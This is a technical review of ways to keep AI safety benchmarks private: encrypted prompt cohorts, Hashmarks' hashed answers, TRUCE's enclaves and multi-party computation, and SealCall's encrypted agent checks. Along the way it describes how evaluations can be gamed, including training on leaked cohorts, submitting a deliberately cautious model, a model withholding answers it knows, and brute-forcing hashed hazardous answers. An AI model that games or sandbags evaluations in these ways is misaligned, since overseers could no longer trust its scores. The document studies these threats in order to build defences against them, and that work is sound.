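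3. The developer freezes its model and sends the auditor a hash of everything that affects the responses, including the weights, inference code, standing instructions, safety filters and settings. This is the developer's commitment. The scope is similar to that in MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, which treats any change that affects the end-to-end workflow as a new system. The developer still knows nothing about the prompts, and the auditor cannot work out the weights from the hash.

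4. The auditor chooses a cohort at random and releases its key. Choosing after the model is frozen, by a method both sides can check, prevents the auditor from picking a cohort to suit a particular model. The developer can now read every prompt in this cohort but cannot open the others, because their keys are unrelated.

5. The developer runs the frozen model on the prompts and returns the responses by a deadline, and the auditor grades them. The developer learns how its model responded and whatever scores the auditor shares, which may reveal something about the grading.

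6. The auditor retires the cohort from secret testing. It can publish the prompts or add them to a practice set. The developer learns nothing new about the remaining cohorts, and the next test uses a different key.

The auditor releases the *decryption key*, which opens the questions, but not the *answer key*, the list of correct answers. AILuminate uses an evaluator, a group of AI models that judge the responses, in place of a simple answer key, because a model can respond acceptably to a dangerous request in many ways. MLCommons keeps the evaluator's details secret, because a developer with a copy could use it to block every response that would lose marks.

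Once the developer decrypts a cohort, it has an ordinary text file that it can copy. Destroying the key or re-encrypting the prompts does not affect that copy. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with the SAT, an American university entrance exam, of which people can remember only a limited amount. The cohort could still give an accurate score next time if the developer deleted its copy, but the auditor could not rely on that. The cohort may also remain secret from a second developer, as long as the first one doesn't share it.

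If the auditor tests through an API, it can decrypt the cohort on its own computer and keep the key, but it still has to retire the cohort afterwards. The separate keys protect the unused cohorts if a thief steals the auditor's files and one of the keys.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for operators deciding which revisions to keep when an AI agent changes its own instructions, memory or tools. Lonkar divides the test material into three parts. The agent can use the development part freely while it works on a revision, and it can use the validation part to compare drafts. The audit part stays hidden until the operators have finalized the revision, the version they will compare it with, the measures and the pass marks.

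To pass, the revision must improve at least one main goal by a meaningful amount without weakening any protected ability beyond a set limit. It must also follow fixed rules, such as limits on which tools the agent may use. Access logs record which questions the operators used and whether the agent saw the results. If anyone uses those results to change the revision, the new version needs a fresh audit sample. A decryption key could enforce the same order. Lonkar supports the proposal with a mathematical analysis and a simulation but has not tried it on a real agent.

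### How large a cohort should be

A hypothetical auditor has 12,000 prompts on twelve topics. The prompt count matches the size of AILuminate's official set, but the other numbers are invented. The auditor divides the prompts into ten cohorts of 1,200, each with 100 prompts per topic. The model gives violating responses to 10% of the prompts in a cohort.

With a different random selection of prompts, the result would have been slightly different. The usual 95% margin for this kind of chance variation is

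1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the violation rate and n is the number of prompts. For a whole cohort this is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,200) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. The auditor can therefore report a violation rate of roughly 8.3% to 11.7%. For a single topic of 100 prompts the margin is 5.9 points, giving a range of about 4% to 16%. One cohort gives a reasonable overall score but says little about individual topics.

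Suppose the developer decrypted cohort 3 last year, and the auditor is about to open cohort 7. To look for signs that the developer has trained on cohort 3, the auditor runs both cohorts on the same frozen model. Comparing this year's result with last year's would not work, because the developer may have made the model safer in the meantime. Cohort 7 also provides this year's official score, so the comparison uses up no extra prompts.

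If both violation rates are around 10%, the 95% margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,200 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 1,200) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. If the model violates the rules on 8% of cohort 3 and 10% of cohort 7, the two-point gap is inconclusive, because chance could easily produce it even if nobody had trained on cohort 3. A gap of three points would be harder to explain by chance.

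A small gap doesn't rule out that the developer trained on the cohort either. If training on cohort 3 had lowered its violation rate by 2.4 points, the auditor would see a statistically significant gap only about half the time. The true effect would have to be about 3.4 points for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The auditor can improve the comparison by rerunning every cohort the developer has already seen. After five tests, it would have 6,000 exposed prompts to compare with 1,200 fresh ones, which reduces the threshold from 2.4 points to 1.9. Adding more exposed prompts could never reduce it below 1.7, because the fresh cohort's own margin would remain.

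Larger cohorts give more precise results but fewer secret tests, as the table shows for the same 12,000 prompts and a violation rate of 10%.

| Cohorts | Prompts in each | Margin for a cohort | Margin for a topic | Smallest conclusive gap between two cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0.5 points | 1.9 points | No fresh cohort left |
| 5 | 2,400 | 1.2 points | 4.2 points | 1.7 points |
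| 10 | 1,200 | 1.7 points | 5.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 600 | 2.4 points | 8.3 points | 3.4 points |

Checking each topic separately for leaks is unreliable. With ten cohorts, the threshold for a single topic is about 8.3 points. If nothing has leaked, twelve independent checks also have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

These margins cover only the selection of prompts. A model may also respond differently to the same prompt, and evaluators make mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues thought evaluator error was the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate, whose evaluator tends to mark too many responses as violations. If it makes the same mistakes equally often on both cohorts, much of the error cancels out when the auditor compares them, but it remains in the published violation rate.

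### How the separation fails

Suppose one cohort contains a prompt asking how to open a certain lock without a key, and another contains the same question in different words. A developer that has seen the first prompt has effectively seen the second. Training on the exposed cohort would then improve the model's results on the fresh cohort too, narrowing the gap the auditor looks for, so even a serious leak could go undetected.

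AILuminate has some of this risk because its suppliers could write several variants of one original prompt, as long as the variants were not essentially the same. MLCommons drew the practice and official sets from the same pool, so related prompts may have ended up in both. Suppliers had to hand over the templates they used, and an auditor who has these templates can keep each family of related prompts in one cohort.

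A cohort is less varied when several of its prompts come from the same template. Suppose a cohort's 1,200 prompts come from 300 templates with four prompts each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the cohort's score rises by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5. Its margin of error then grows from 1.7 to 2.7 points, and the smallest conclusive gap between two such cohorts grows from 2.4 to 3.8 points.

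Using the same suppliers for every cohort causes a similar problem. If one supplier writes a third of every cohort, a leak at that supplier exposes a third of every future test. The auditor could give each supplier its own cohorts, but then scores might differ between cohorts only because the suppliers' prompts differ in style or difficulty. MLCommons also plans to accept prompts from member organisations' volunteers and the public. Staff of Google and Meta are among AILuminate's authors, and a volunteer from a company like these could write prompts that later test their employer's model. MLCommons plans to record authorship, which would let it leave those prompts out of that company's test.

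Cohorts can also differ in difficulty if the auditor fills them in the order the prompts arrive, or replaces retired prompts with harder ones. Random division avoids this on average, and the 2.4-point threshold allows for differences that arise by chance. The auditor can also test an older open-weight model on its own computer, which keeps the prompts private. If this model also does three points better on the exposed cohort, and its developer never had access to the prompts, that cohort is probably just easier.

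Separate keys offer little protection if one person holds all of them. That person, or anyone who broke into their computer, could leak every cohort at once. Generating all the keys from one master key creates the same risk. A safer approach is to split each key among three people so that any two can rebuild it but no one person can. This prevents a single dishonest employee from opening a cohort early, but not two who work together.

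The order of the steps matters as much as the encryption, because a developer that receives the key before freezing its model can train on the 1,200 prompts, or add a filter that refuses them, and then commit to the altered model. The hash will match, but the score will be misleading. Both sides therefore need a dated record that the developer committed to its model before receiving the key. The auditor should also accept only one commitment per key, or the developer could commit to twenty models and report the best one. Even then, a developer could commit to one model and generate the responses with another. This cannot be detected from the hash alone; someone would have to check which model ran.

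## Publishing questions while hiding answers in Hashmarks

In some safety tests, the answers are more dangerous than the questions. A list of bioterrorism questions with correct answers would amount to a manual, so an auditor cannot publish it like an ordinary benchmark. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions in full and the answers only as hashes. A developer could then check whether its model answers correctly, while people who don't know the answers would learn little from the file.

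Many websites protect passwords this way. They store a hash of each password, then hash what the person types at login and compare the two hashes.

### Building and scoring the test

A hashmark, as Bricman calls such a test, starts with several experts in a hazardous field and an auditor who collects their work. Each expert writes questions with short answers, then puts each question and its answer together through a deliberately slow hash function H:

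h = H(question, answer).

The expert sends the auditor the question and the hash h, but not the answer.

The auditor then sends each expert the questions that the other experts wrote, without the hashes. The experts answer the questions they can, leave the rest blank, hash their answers in the same way and return the hashes. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes do not match. Identical answers to a question have identical hashes, so the auditor can check for agreement without reading any answers. It can also recognise a blank by hashing a blank answer.

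The auditor publishes the remaining questions and their hashes. To score its model, a developer asks it each question, hashes each answer together with its question, and counts how many results match the published hashes.

The developer sees every question and learns which of its model's answers are right, but it receives no reference answers. The auditor sees the questions and hashes, and doesn't need the model or its responses. Each expert also sees the other experts' questions. Hashmarks therefore keeps the developer's model secret from the auditor, but doesn't keep the auditor's questions secret from the developer. A developer could hire its own experts to answer the published questions and train the model on their answers.

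### Guessing the answers

Anyone can hash a guess and check whether it matches the published hash. A yes-or-no question takes at most two guesses and a four-option multiple-choice question takes at most four, so a slower hash function hardly helps.

Hashing speed matters for longer lists. Suppose an attacker has a list of one million plausible answers, such as the names of chemicals, and each hash takes one second. Trying them all would take about 11.6 days on one processor, or about 17 minutes on a thousand.

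Bricman suggests a slower setting for Argon2id, a password hash function that makes the computer fill a block of memory and go over it repeatedly. The paper estimates that one core of an ordinary processor would compute one hash per minute with about 100 megabytes of memory and 128 passes. The copy of *Hashmarks* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the same speed for only 32 passes. Four times as many passes should take about four times as long, so an auditor would need to measure the speed before relying on either estimate.

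| Possible answers | One second per hash, one processor | One second per hash, 1,000 processors | One minute per hash, one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 4 seconds | 1 second | 4 minutes |
| 10,000 (a four-digit number) | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds | 6.9 days |
| 1,000,000 (a long list of names) | 11.6 days | 17 minutes | 1.9 years |
| 26¹⁰ (ten random letters) | 4.5 million years | 4,500 years | 270 million years |

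The large memory block makes it harder to speed up the attack with specialised chips, because each simultaneous guess needs its own block. Slow hashing also delays honest developers, but much less. At one minute per hash, scoring 1,000 answers takes about 17 hours on one core, while trying a million guesses for each of the 1,000 questions takes 1,900 years.

The question also serves as a *salt*, extra text included in the hash so that identical answers to different questions have different hashes. Without a salt, an attacker could hash the list of chemical names once and look up every answer in the resulting table, instead of hashing the list again for each question. Everyone can read the salt, so it doesn't slow down an attack on a single question. A commitment can use a secret random number to prevent guessing, but a hashmark can't, because developers need the salt to score their models.

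A capable model can shorten the list of guesses. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question only 2% of the time. If someone asks it 100 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Hashing all 100 answers at one per minute takes less than two hours. Without the published hash, the person asking would not know which answer to trust.

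Bricman acknowledges this attack and replies that such a model already had some of the knowledge. The scheme is meant to make guessing hard enough that attackers look elsewhere, not impossible. That is reasonable for a file that must stay secure for a few months. But the auditor cannot recall the file once people have downloaded it, and later attackers will have better models and cheaper computers.

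Bricman also considers a system that would reveal only the total score, not which answers were right. An attacker could still work this out by changing one answer at a time. If the total falls, the replaced answer was right.

When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that many questions would be suitable. Each answer has to be one of a vast number of possibilities, yet precise enough that it can be given in only one way. The agreement check makes suitable questions even rarer, because it removes those whose answers only one expert knows.

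### The cost of exact matching

Changing one character of an answer changes its whole hash, so a hashmark cannot give credit for a nearly correct answer. Bricman says developers must hash answers "exactly as the experts have done", but does not include a normalisation step. A working version would need one to convert different ways of writing the same answer to one standard form before hashing.

Answers can be hard to normalise. The paper suggests asking for a chemical's SMILES string, which describes a molecule in a line of text. But CCO and OCC both represent ethanol, so a model could give a correct answer and still fail. Converting answers to lower case, a common way to standardise text, would turn the string for cyclohexane (C1CCCCC1) into the string for a different chemical, benzene (c1ccccc1).

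Spelling differences can also make the auditor discard good questions while building the test. Suppose five experts know an answer and each has a 90% chance of writing it in the usual form. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An auditor who required all five hashes to match would lose at least a third of the good questions, and could not tell from the hashes that the experts had meant the same thing.

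If the experts agree on a wrong answer, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and outsiders cannot find the mistake because they see only hashes of the answers. Epoch AI could correct the many errors in FrontierMath because it had readable solutions. In a hashmark, spelling differences and wrong reference answers both tend to lower a knowledgeable model's score, which makes the model look safer than it is.

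Questions about many dangerous skills, such as working out why an experiment failed, have no single short answer. Mathematical proofs raise the same difficulty. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) published ten research-level questions with encrypted answers, then released the answers on February 13, 2026. Human experts have to grade the responses because a question may have several correct proofs. Encryption suited this test because the organisers wanted everyone to read the answers eventually, but an auditor would never want to release answers about bioterrorism.

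Other benchmarks hide the answers in ways that allow more flexible grading. *QuArch* (2025), a test of knowledge about computer design, uses a language model to compare responses with reference solutions. The solutions stay encrypted on the user's disk, and the testing program decrypts them only in memory. This guards against accidental leaks, but a determined user could probably extract the solutions, since their own computer decrypts them. *BetterBench* (2024) describes the even simpler precaution of encrypting the test files and publishing the key. This keeps ordinary web crawlers from collecting the answers, but anyone who wants to read them still can.

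*DEP* (2026) describes a system that keeps the answers and the grading program on the benchmark's own server. Developers submit their models' responses and receive scores. The server's operator could limit the number of attempts, whereas anyone with a hashmark can test guesses in private for years. But the operator has to store the dangerous answers and see the responses.

Bricman sees an advantage in exact matching because it gives no credit for partial progress to someone trying to train a model to find the answers. This is weak protection. Abouzaid and colleagues observe that FrontierMath's short, automatically checkable answers make it suitable for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Once an attacker has guessed an answer, they can also train on the answer itself without using the hash again.

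### Dangerous questions and the escrow proposal

A question can be hazardous even without its answer if it draws attention to a dangerous method. Bricman cites a report on al-Qaeda's files, in which a member wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said how simple they were to make. Hiding the answers could also attract people who enjoy breaking codes.

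The paper suggests mixing in less sensitive questions as decoys, but these make the score harder to interpret. If only 100 of 1,000 questions concern serious dangers, a model could score 90% while missing all 100, or 10% by answering only those 100 correctly. Both cases are unlikely, but the overall score cannot rule them out.

Another suggestion is to release the questions in stages, encrypting the second group with a key derived from the correct answers to the first. No person or organisation would then have to release the key. The key would have to come from a hash with a different salt, because otherwise the published hash would itself be the key. An attacker who guessed the first group's answers could still decrypt the second group. A developer whose model failed the first group could not test it on the second, even if the model knew the second group's answers.

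On LessWrong, a commenter who was creating sensitive tests argued that the questions often contain too much dangerous information to publish, even when mixed with decoys. The commenter proposed an organisation that would work like an escrow company. The auditor would send it the private questions, and the developer a copy of the model. The organisation would run the test on secure computers, report the score and prove that it had deleted everything.

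One commenter suggested in reply that strict confidentiality agreements might be enough if the organisation could not prove deletion. The commenter also warned that a huge model built for the developer's own systems would be difficult to move, and described an international inspector who would set up the test inside the developer's data centre and make sure the questions and logs were deleted afterwards.

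Escrow is the stronger idea for dangerous questions. It keeps the questions private, permits flexible grading and gives attackers no hashes to test guesses against. But the escrow organisation must be trusted with both the model and the questions, and proving that no copy remains is very difficult. Using the developer's data centre avoids moving the model but puts the questions back on the developer's machines. Rajore and colleagues later considered trusted third parties as part of TRUCE. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes replacing the outside organisation with a trusted language model in a secured computing environment. Both sides would then have to trust that model and the hardware.

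### Checking a reported score

Bricman accepts that a hashmark is useful only to developers who want to know their own results, because developers can report any score they like. A developer could claim a perfect score by copying the published hashes and presenting them as its model's results. For their mathematics questions, Abouzaid and colleagues asked participants to share complete transcripts, but in a test of dangerous knowledge such transcripts would reveal the correct answers.

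An expert who knows an answer could check a high score by sending the developer a new random number and asking for a hash of the answer combined with that number. The developer could not calculate this new hash from the published one. This general method, which is not part of the Hashmarks proposal, would show that the developer has the answer, but not that the model produced it.

In *P4Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs instead. They publish the problems, and developers submit proofs that their answers are correct, which anyone can verify without learning the answers. They tried this on two kinds of mathematical problem. In one, the model must assign "true" or "false" to each variable so that a logical formula holds. In the other, it must find an unknown power, such as the x for which 3ˣ leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7 (the answer is 3). A computer can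 check these answers by calculation, which is not possible for most questions about biology. A developer could in principle prove that it knows an answer matching a hashmark's published hash, but because the hash function is slow, the proof would take a very large amount of computation. Such a proof would also not show whether the answer came from the model or from a person.

A false low score is harder to detect, because a developer that wants its model to look harmless can withhold correct answers. The model itself might also give wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly. Bricman suggests that techniques for reading or altering a model's internal activity might sometimes help with this, but the hashes don't protect against it.

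An outside retest is a more practical check. *QuArch* requires researchers to submit their models for testing on a hidden set of questions before they can appear on its leaderboard. In First Proof's first round, anyone could try the questions, and the organisers neither enforced rules nor graded the results. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a later round in which the organisers tested and graded four systems themselves. *Towards AI Safety Infrastructure Talk and Outline* proposes that auditors issue certificates of their results that let others detect any later change to a score. But the auditor would first need access to the model, which Hashmarks was meant to make unnecessary.

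Bricman hoped that developers could one day avoid this by proving cryptographically that a particular model had produced a score on the right questions. Such a proof would expose a developer that invented its score or answered the questions by hand, but not one that had trained the model to fail.

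## Third parties, enclaves and joint encrypted computation in TRUCE

An auditor who wants to measure a model's score rather than accept the developer's figure has to bring the model and the questions together somewhere. TRUCE, a 2024 proposal by Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India, compares five ways to do this according to whom the two sides trust. In May of that year, they also released open-source software that supports all five. A developer asks to test its model on a private dataset, the dataset's owner, who acts as the auditor, accepts or refuses, and the software posts the score on a public leaderboard.

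### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | Who must be trusted | Who can read the questions | Who can read the weights | Who computes the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Developer | Auditor and developer | Developer | Auditor |
| Open model on the auditor's machine | Auditor | Auditor | Everyone | Auditor |
| Third party | Third party | Auditor and third party | Developer and third party | Third party |
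| Secure enclave | Makers of the enclave's hardware and software | Auditor | Developer | Program in the enclave |
| Secure multi-party computation | Both sides, to follow the protocol | Auditor | Developer | Both sides jointly |

ARC-AGI's semi-private tests use the first arrangement. The second works only when the developer has published the weights. The other three are meant for cases where both the model and the questions are secret.

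With a third party, the auditor hands over its questions and reference answers, and the developer hands over its weights and inference code. The third party runs the model on an ordinary computer and compares each response with the reference answer. If z_i is 1 when response i matches and 0 when it doesn't, the score on t questions is

(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_t) / t.

The third party then publishes the score. The developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights, but the third party could copy both. A commenter proposed the same escrow idea for Hashmarks, and it has the same weakness there. A developer that will not give its weights to an auditor has little reason to give them to someone else.

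A secure enclave replaces the third party with a sealed machine. The enclave has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt files for it, and a private key that never leaves it. The developer encrypts its model with the public key, and the auditor encrypts its questions the same way. The program in the enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases the score. The company that operates the machine handles only encrypted files. The model's architecture also stays hidden, because the inference code runs inside the enclave.

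Rajore and colleagues say that nobody can access the enclave, including the service that hosts it, but this is true only if the hardware and software work as intended. They also leave out remote attestation, which both sides need to check that the public key belongs to an enclave running the agreed program. Their software gives the parties a temporary certificate for each test, but this only helps them recognise each other.

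### Calculating with split numbers

In secure multi-party computation, the developer and the auditor each use their own computer, so they need no shared machine. TRUCE uses EzPC, a Microsoft system for this kind of computation.

Suppose the auditor's question contains the number 6, the developer's model contains the weight 7, and both sides keep only the last two digits of every result. The auditor splits 6 into two random shares, 41 and 65, which add up to 106 and so leave 06, and sends 65 to the developer. The developer splits 7 into 88 and 19 and sends 88 to the auditor. To add 6 and 7, each side would add the shares it holds, as in the earlier example with 7 and 5.

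Multiplication is harder. The product (41 + 65) × (88 + 19) includes 41 × 19, and neither side knows both of those numbers. A common solution uses a third computer, called a dealer, to prepare random numbers in advance. Here the dealer picks a = 31 and b = 12, multiplies them to get 372, and keeps the last two digits, 72. It then splits 31, 12 and 72 into two shares each and gives each side one share of every number.

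| Number | Auditor's share | Developer's share | Total (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, x | 41 | 65 | 6 |
| Weight, w | 88 | 19 | 7 |
| a | 80 | 51 | 31 |
| b | 47 | 65 | 12 |
| a × b | 15 | 57 | 72 |
| x − a | 61 | 14 | 75 |
| w − b | 41 | 54 | 95 |
| x × w | 65 | 77 | 42 |

Both sides announce their shares of x − a and w − b, so both learn the totals 75 and 95. These totals reveal nothing about 6 and 7 to someone who doesn't know a or b. The two sides then use the identity

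xw = ab + (x − a)b + (w − b)a + (x − a)(w − b).

Each side can compute its share of the first three terms without the other's help, and the auditor adds the last term to its share. The results, 65 and 77, add up to 142, which reduces to 42 modulo 100, matching 6 × 7.

Each of the dealer's numbers can safely be used only once. If the same *a* hid two secret numbers, anyone could subtract one announced total from the other and learn the difference between the secrets. A model performs billions of multiplications, so the dealer has to supply a great many numbers, although the two sides can save work by handling whole tables of numbers together.

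The other steps in a language model take more work. Some involve exponentials, divisions and square roots, and many depend on whether a number is positive or negative. An ordinary computer checks the sign almost instantly, but here each side holds only a share of the number, which on its own reveals nothing about the number. Rounding also takes extra work, because these systems store fractions as whole numbers with a fixed number of binary places, and each multiplication doubles the number of places. The two sides then have to trim the result, which requires another comparison of hidden numbers.

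*Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) presents the method that TRUCE used for its experiments. A dealer splits a function into two keys, one for each side. Each side applies its key to the same disguised number and gets a share of the correct result. To compute one common step in Meta's Llama 2 models, the method starts with a simple function and subtracts a small correction found in a table of 1,024 entries. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 performs this step about 45 million times to process 128 tokens (words or parts of words).

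### Running times in 2024

Rajore and colleagues tested three language models and VGG16, an image classifier. BERT-base classified the sentiment of sentences, Airavata answered questions in Indian languages, and Llama2-7B predicted missing words in the Lambada test. The tests ran on rented machines with one Nvidia H100 chip each. The multi-party tests used two of these machines, connected at 24 gigabits per second. The researchers averaged the running time over ten inputs per model, each 100 tokens long for the language models.

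| Model and test | Questions or images | Third party, seconds each | Enclave, seconds each | Multi-party, seconds each | Multi-party, total data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SST2 | 1,821 | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 | 1.4 TB |
| Airavata, IndicXNLI | 5,010 | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 | 75.7 TB |
| Llama2-7B, Lambada | 5,153 | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 | 199 TB |
| VGG16, ImageNet-1k | 10,000 | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.329 | 3.2 TB |

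The enclave added about 1% to the running time for Llama 2 and 18% for BERT-base. Multi-party computation took between 230 and 1,460 times as long as an ordinary run. At these speeds, the whole Lambada test would take under five minutes in an enclave and 17.5 hours with multi-party computation.

Rajore and colleagues call the multi-party overhead "tractable". Three of them also helped write *Sigma*, so they are partly judging their own work. An overnight run would be acceptable for many audits, but their reported times appear to leave out delivering the dealer's keys. Gupta and colleagues report in *Sigma* that one 128-token input to Llama2-7B needs 255 gigabytes of keys. In their tests, the dealer took 20 seconds to generate the keys and 217 seconds to send them, and the calculation took another 23 seconds. In the 12 seconds TRUCE reports, its faster connection could carry only about 37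 gigabytes in one direction. At the speeds in *Sigma*, the full Lambada test would take about 15 days and use 1.3 million gigabytes of keys.

Distance also matters, because an auditor and a developer would rarely have their computers in the same building. Over a simulated long-distance connection of 305 megabits per second, Gupta and colleagues needed 5.7 minutes per input, not counting the keys. The data totals in TRUCE are also uncertain. Its figure for Llama 2 works out to 39 gigabytes per question, while *Sigma* gives 12 gigabytes for a slightly longer input to the same model. Rajore and colleagues do not explain the difference.

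TRUCE gives no accuracy figures, but *Sigma* suggests the rounding has little effect on accuracy. Llama2-7B scored 70.17% on Lambada in an ordinary run and 69.92% under multi-party computation, a difference of about 13 questions out of 5,153. BERT-base scored 92.55% on SST2 both ways.

### Costs in 2025 and 2026

Earlier systems were much slower. *Puma* (2023) needed about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. The newest results improve on *Sigma* only modestly. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran *FuseFSS* and *Sigma* on the same newer hardware. For a 64-token input to LLaMA-7B, *FuseFSS* took 8.9 seconds and needed 134 gigabytes of keys, while *Sigma* took 10.9 seconds and needed 146 gigabytes. With the newer Llama-3.1-8B, *FuseFSS* took 10.6 seconds and needed 160 gigabytes of keys.

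These times also leave out the work of preparing the keys, and a realistic network would lengthen them. Ma and colleagues measured 1.15 seconds for BERT-base but estimate 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a long-distance one. Their standard setting treats the model's weights as public and hides only the user's input. They say the method can be combined with secret weights, but a proprietary model may not run at the same speed.

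Long answers would be slower still, because a language model produces its answer one token at a time. In the FuseFSS tests, LLaMA-7B took 5.6 seconds to process the shortest input, which was 16 tokens. If each new token took that long, a 500-token answer would take about 46 minutes. This is a rough estimate, since a system could reuse some earlier calculations. The largest models tested in *Sigma* and *FuseFSS* have 13 billion parameters. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) finds that most experiments still use models about the size of BERT, and that encrypted calculation remains orders of magnitude slower than ordinary use.

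Some researchers reduce the overhead by combining an enclave with ordinary chips. *SecureInfer* (2025) divides a language model between an enclave and an unprotected graphics chip, and takes about twice as long as the graphics chip alone. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights on the cloud company's chips and puts the user's text in an enclave. The enclave adds random numbers M, called a mask, to its data E and sends the sum to the chips, which multiply it by the weights W and return EW + MW. The enclave then subtracts MW, which it calculates from products the chips prepared earlier.

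In their tests, this reduced the share of tokens that known attacks could recover from over 97.5% to 1.34%. But as the paper describes the masks, the enclave builds them all from a limited set of patterns that the cloud company knows, so they can leak information about the data. For example, with one pattern, (1, 2), the mask is always (k, 2k) for some secret k. If the data is (E₁, E₂), the company receives E₁ + k and E₂ + 2k. It can double the first number and subtract the second to get 2E₁ − E₂, which no longer contains k. With more patterns the company learns less, but the design always uses fewer than it would need to hide everything. Huang and colleagues say the masks look fully random to the cloud company, which is hard to reconcile with this construction. Their tests show that particular attacks failed, but a better attack might succeed.

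### Cheating and collusion

All five arrangements calculate a score for whatever model and questions they receive, so a developer can still submit an unusually cautious model and an auditor can submit wrong reference answers. Encryption can make either problem harder to notice, because neither side can inspect what the other supplied.

The version of EzPC that Rajore and colleagues tested relies on the dealer, so their claim that EzPC lets parties calculate together without trusting anyone is too strong. In the multiplication example, both sides know that x − a is 75. If the dealer tells the developer that a is 31, the developer can add the two numbers, get 106, and conclude that the auditor's secret number is 6. Gupta and colleagues mention ways to produce the random numbers without a dealer, but used one in their own work. The dealer is still a smaller risk than a third party that runs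 the whole test, because it never receives the questions or the weights and has to collude with one side to learn anything.

Adding parties can make collusion harder, depending on the protocol, but it also slows the computation. In tests on small neural networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to four multiplied the running time by 1.7 to 4.6, even with no network delay.

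Even without collusion, the fastest systems assume that both sides are semi-honest. Suppose the two sides hold shares of the number of correct answers, and the developer adds 5 to its share before they combine them. The total rises by 5, and the auditor can't tell. Stronger protocols can detect such changes. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that Mosformer, their system for dishonest parties, runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as several semi-honest systems. These models are small, so the result doesn't show that the stronger protection would be practical for a large one.

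The scoring rule is another limitation. TRUCE counts a response as correct when it matches the reference answer, which works for labelling sentiment or filling in a missing word. Tests with open-ended answers, such as AILuminate, use other AI models as graders. An enclave could run a grader alongside the model under test. With multi-party computation, the two sides would have to run the grader under encryption too, or show the responses to whoever grades them.

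No arrangement hides what the score reveals. If a test has only one question, for example, the score shows whether the model answered it correctly. An auditor that receives full responses may also be able to infer something about the weights. Gupta and colleagues treat such inference as a separate problem, and in 2024 they knew of these attacks only on very simple networks.

### Checking a benchmark that nobody else can read

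Rajore and colleagues suggest that an independent reviewer could check a private benchmark by inspecting a random sample of its questions. The reviewer picks 100 question numbers at random, and the benchmark's owner reveals those questions and answers. If the reviewer finds no fault in any of them, the benchmark is probably at least 95% sound. If fewer than 95% of the questions were good, the chance of drawing 100 good ones in a row would be less than about

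0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006.

The same rule would reject many decent benchmarks, because a single bad question in the sample is enough for the benchmark to fail. A benchmark with 99% good questions would pass only 37% of the time, and one with 97% about 5% of the time. It would often be more useful for the reviewer to count the bad questions and publish an estimate.

If a benchmark has many errors, a small sample is enough to find one. At FrontierMath's error rate of 42%, the chance that ten randomly chosen problems would all be sound is about 0.4%. But the reviewer has to recognise an error on sight, which is hard when the problems are so difficult.

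A dishonest owner could also wait until the reviewer has picked question numbers and then write good questions for those numbers. To prevent this, the owner first publishes a separate commitment to each question and its answer. The reviewer then picks the numbers, and the owner opens only those commitments. The owner can't change the questions after learning which ones were picked, and the rest of the benchmark stays secret.

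The owner might still show the reviewer a good benchmark and use a bad one in the test. Rajore and colleagues therefore want the developer to receive the same commitments as the reviewer. An enclave can check that the questions it receives match those commitments. With multi-party computation, the owner would need a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same questions, which would require more computation.

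The reviewer could run a checking program on the whole benchmark, inside an enclave or through multi-party computation, and see only the result. The program could count duplicates or the number of questions on each topic. It would be much less reliable at spotting a wrong answer to a hard question, and Rajore and colleagues accept that their methods may miss some faults. For a benchmark like FrontierMath, an expert would still have to read a sample, and the owner would have to trust that expert to keep it secret.

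## A controller that holds the decryption key in SealCall

SealCall checks the actions that software agents propose to take, not how models perform on a benchmark. It is useful here because Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, specify which party does the calculation, which holds the decryption key and which decides what to release. An auditor planning an encrypted model test has to settle the same three questions.

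An agent is a language model that can use tools such as email and files. Suppose a company lets its agent read internal price lists and asks it to email a customer the public version of a quotation. An outside security company could check the email before it goes out, but would normally have to read the instructions, the email and the source of its contents. This would expose the internal prices even if the agent never sent the email. SealCall lets the security company do part of this check on encrypted data.

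### Three domains and one key

Luo and colleagues divide the work among three domains. Different organisations can run the domains, or one organisation can run all three if it keeps their data and keys separate.

| Domain | What it can read | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution | The task, the agent's actions and the history | Proposes actions |
| User control (the trusted controller) | Everything the agent supplies, and the decrypted scores | Holds the decryption key and releases or blocks actions |
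| Audit service (the security company's server) | Encrypted data, plus any examples the company wrote itself | Calculates encrypted scores |

A check takes six steps, the first two of which happen only once.

1. The controller generates the keys and keeps the decryption key. It gives the server a public key for encrypting data and evaluation keys, which allow calculations on encrypted data but cannot decrypt it.

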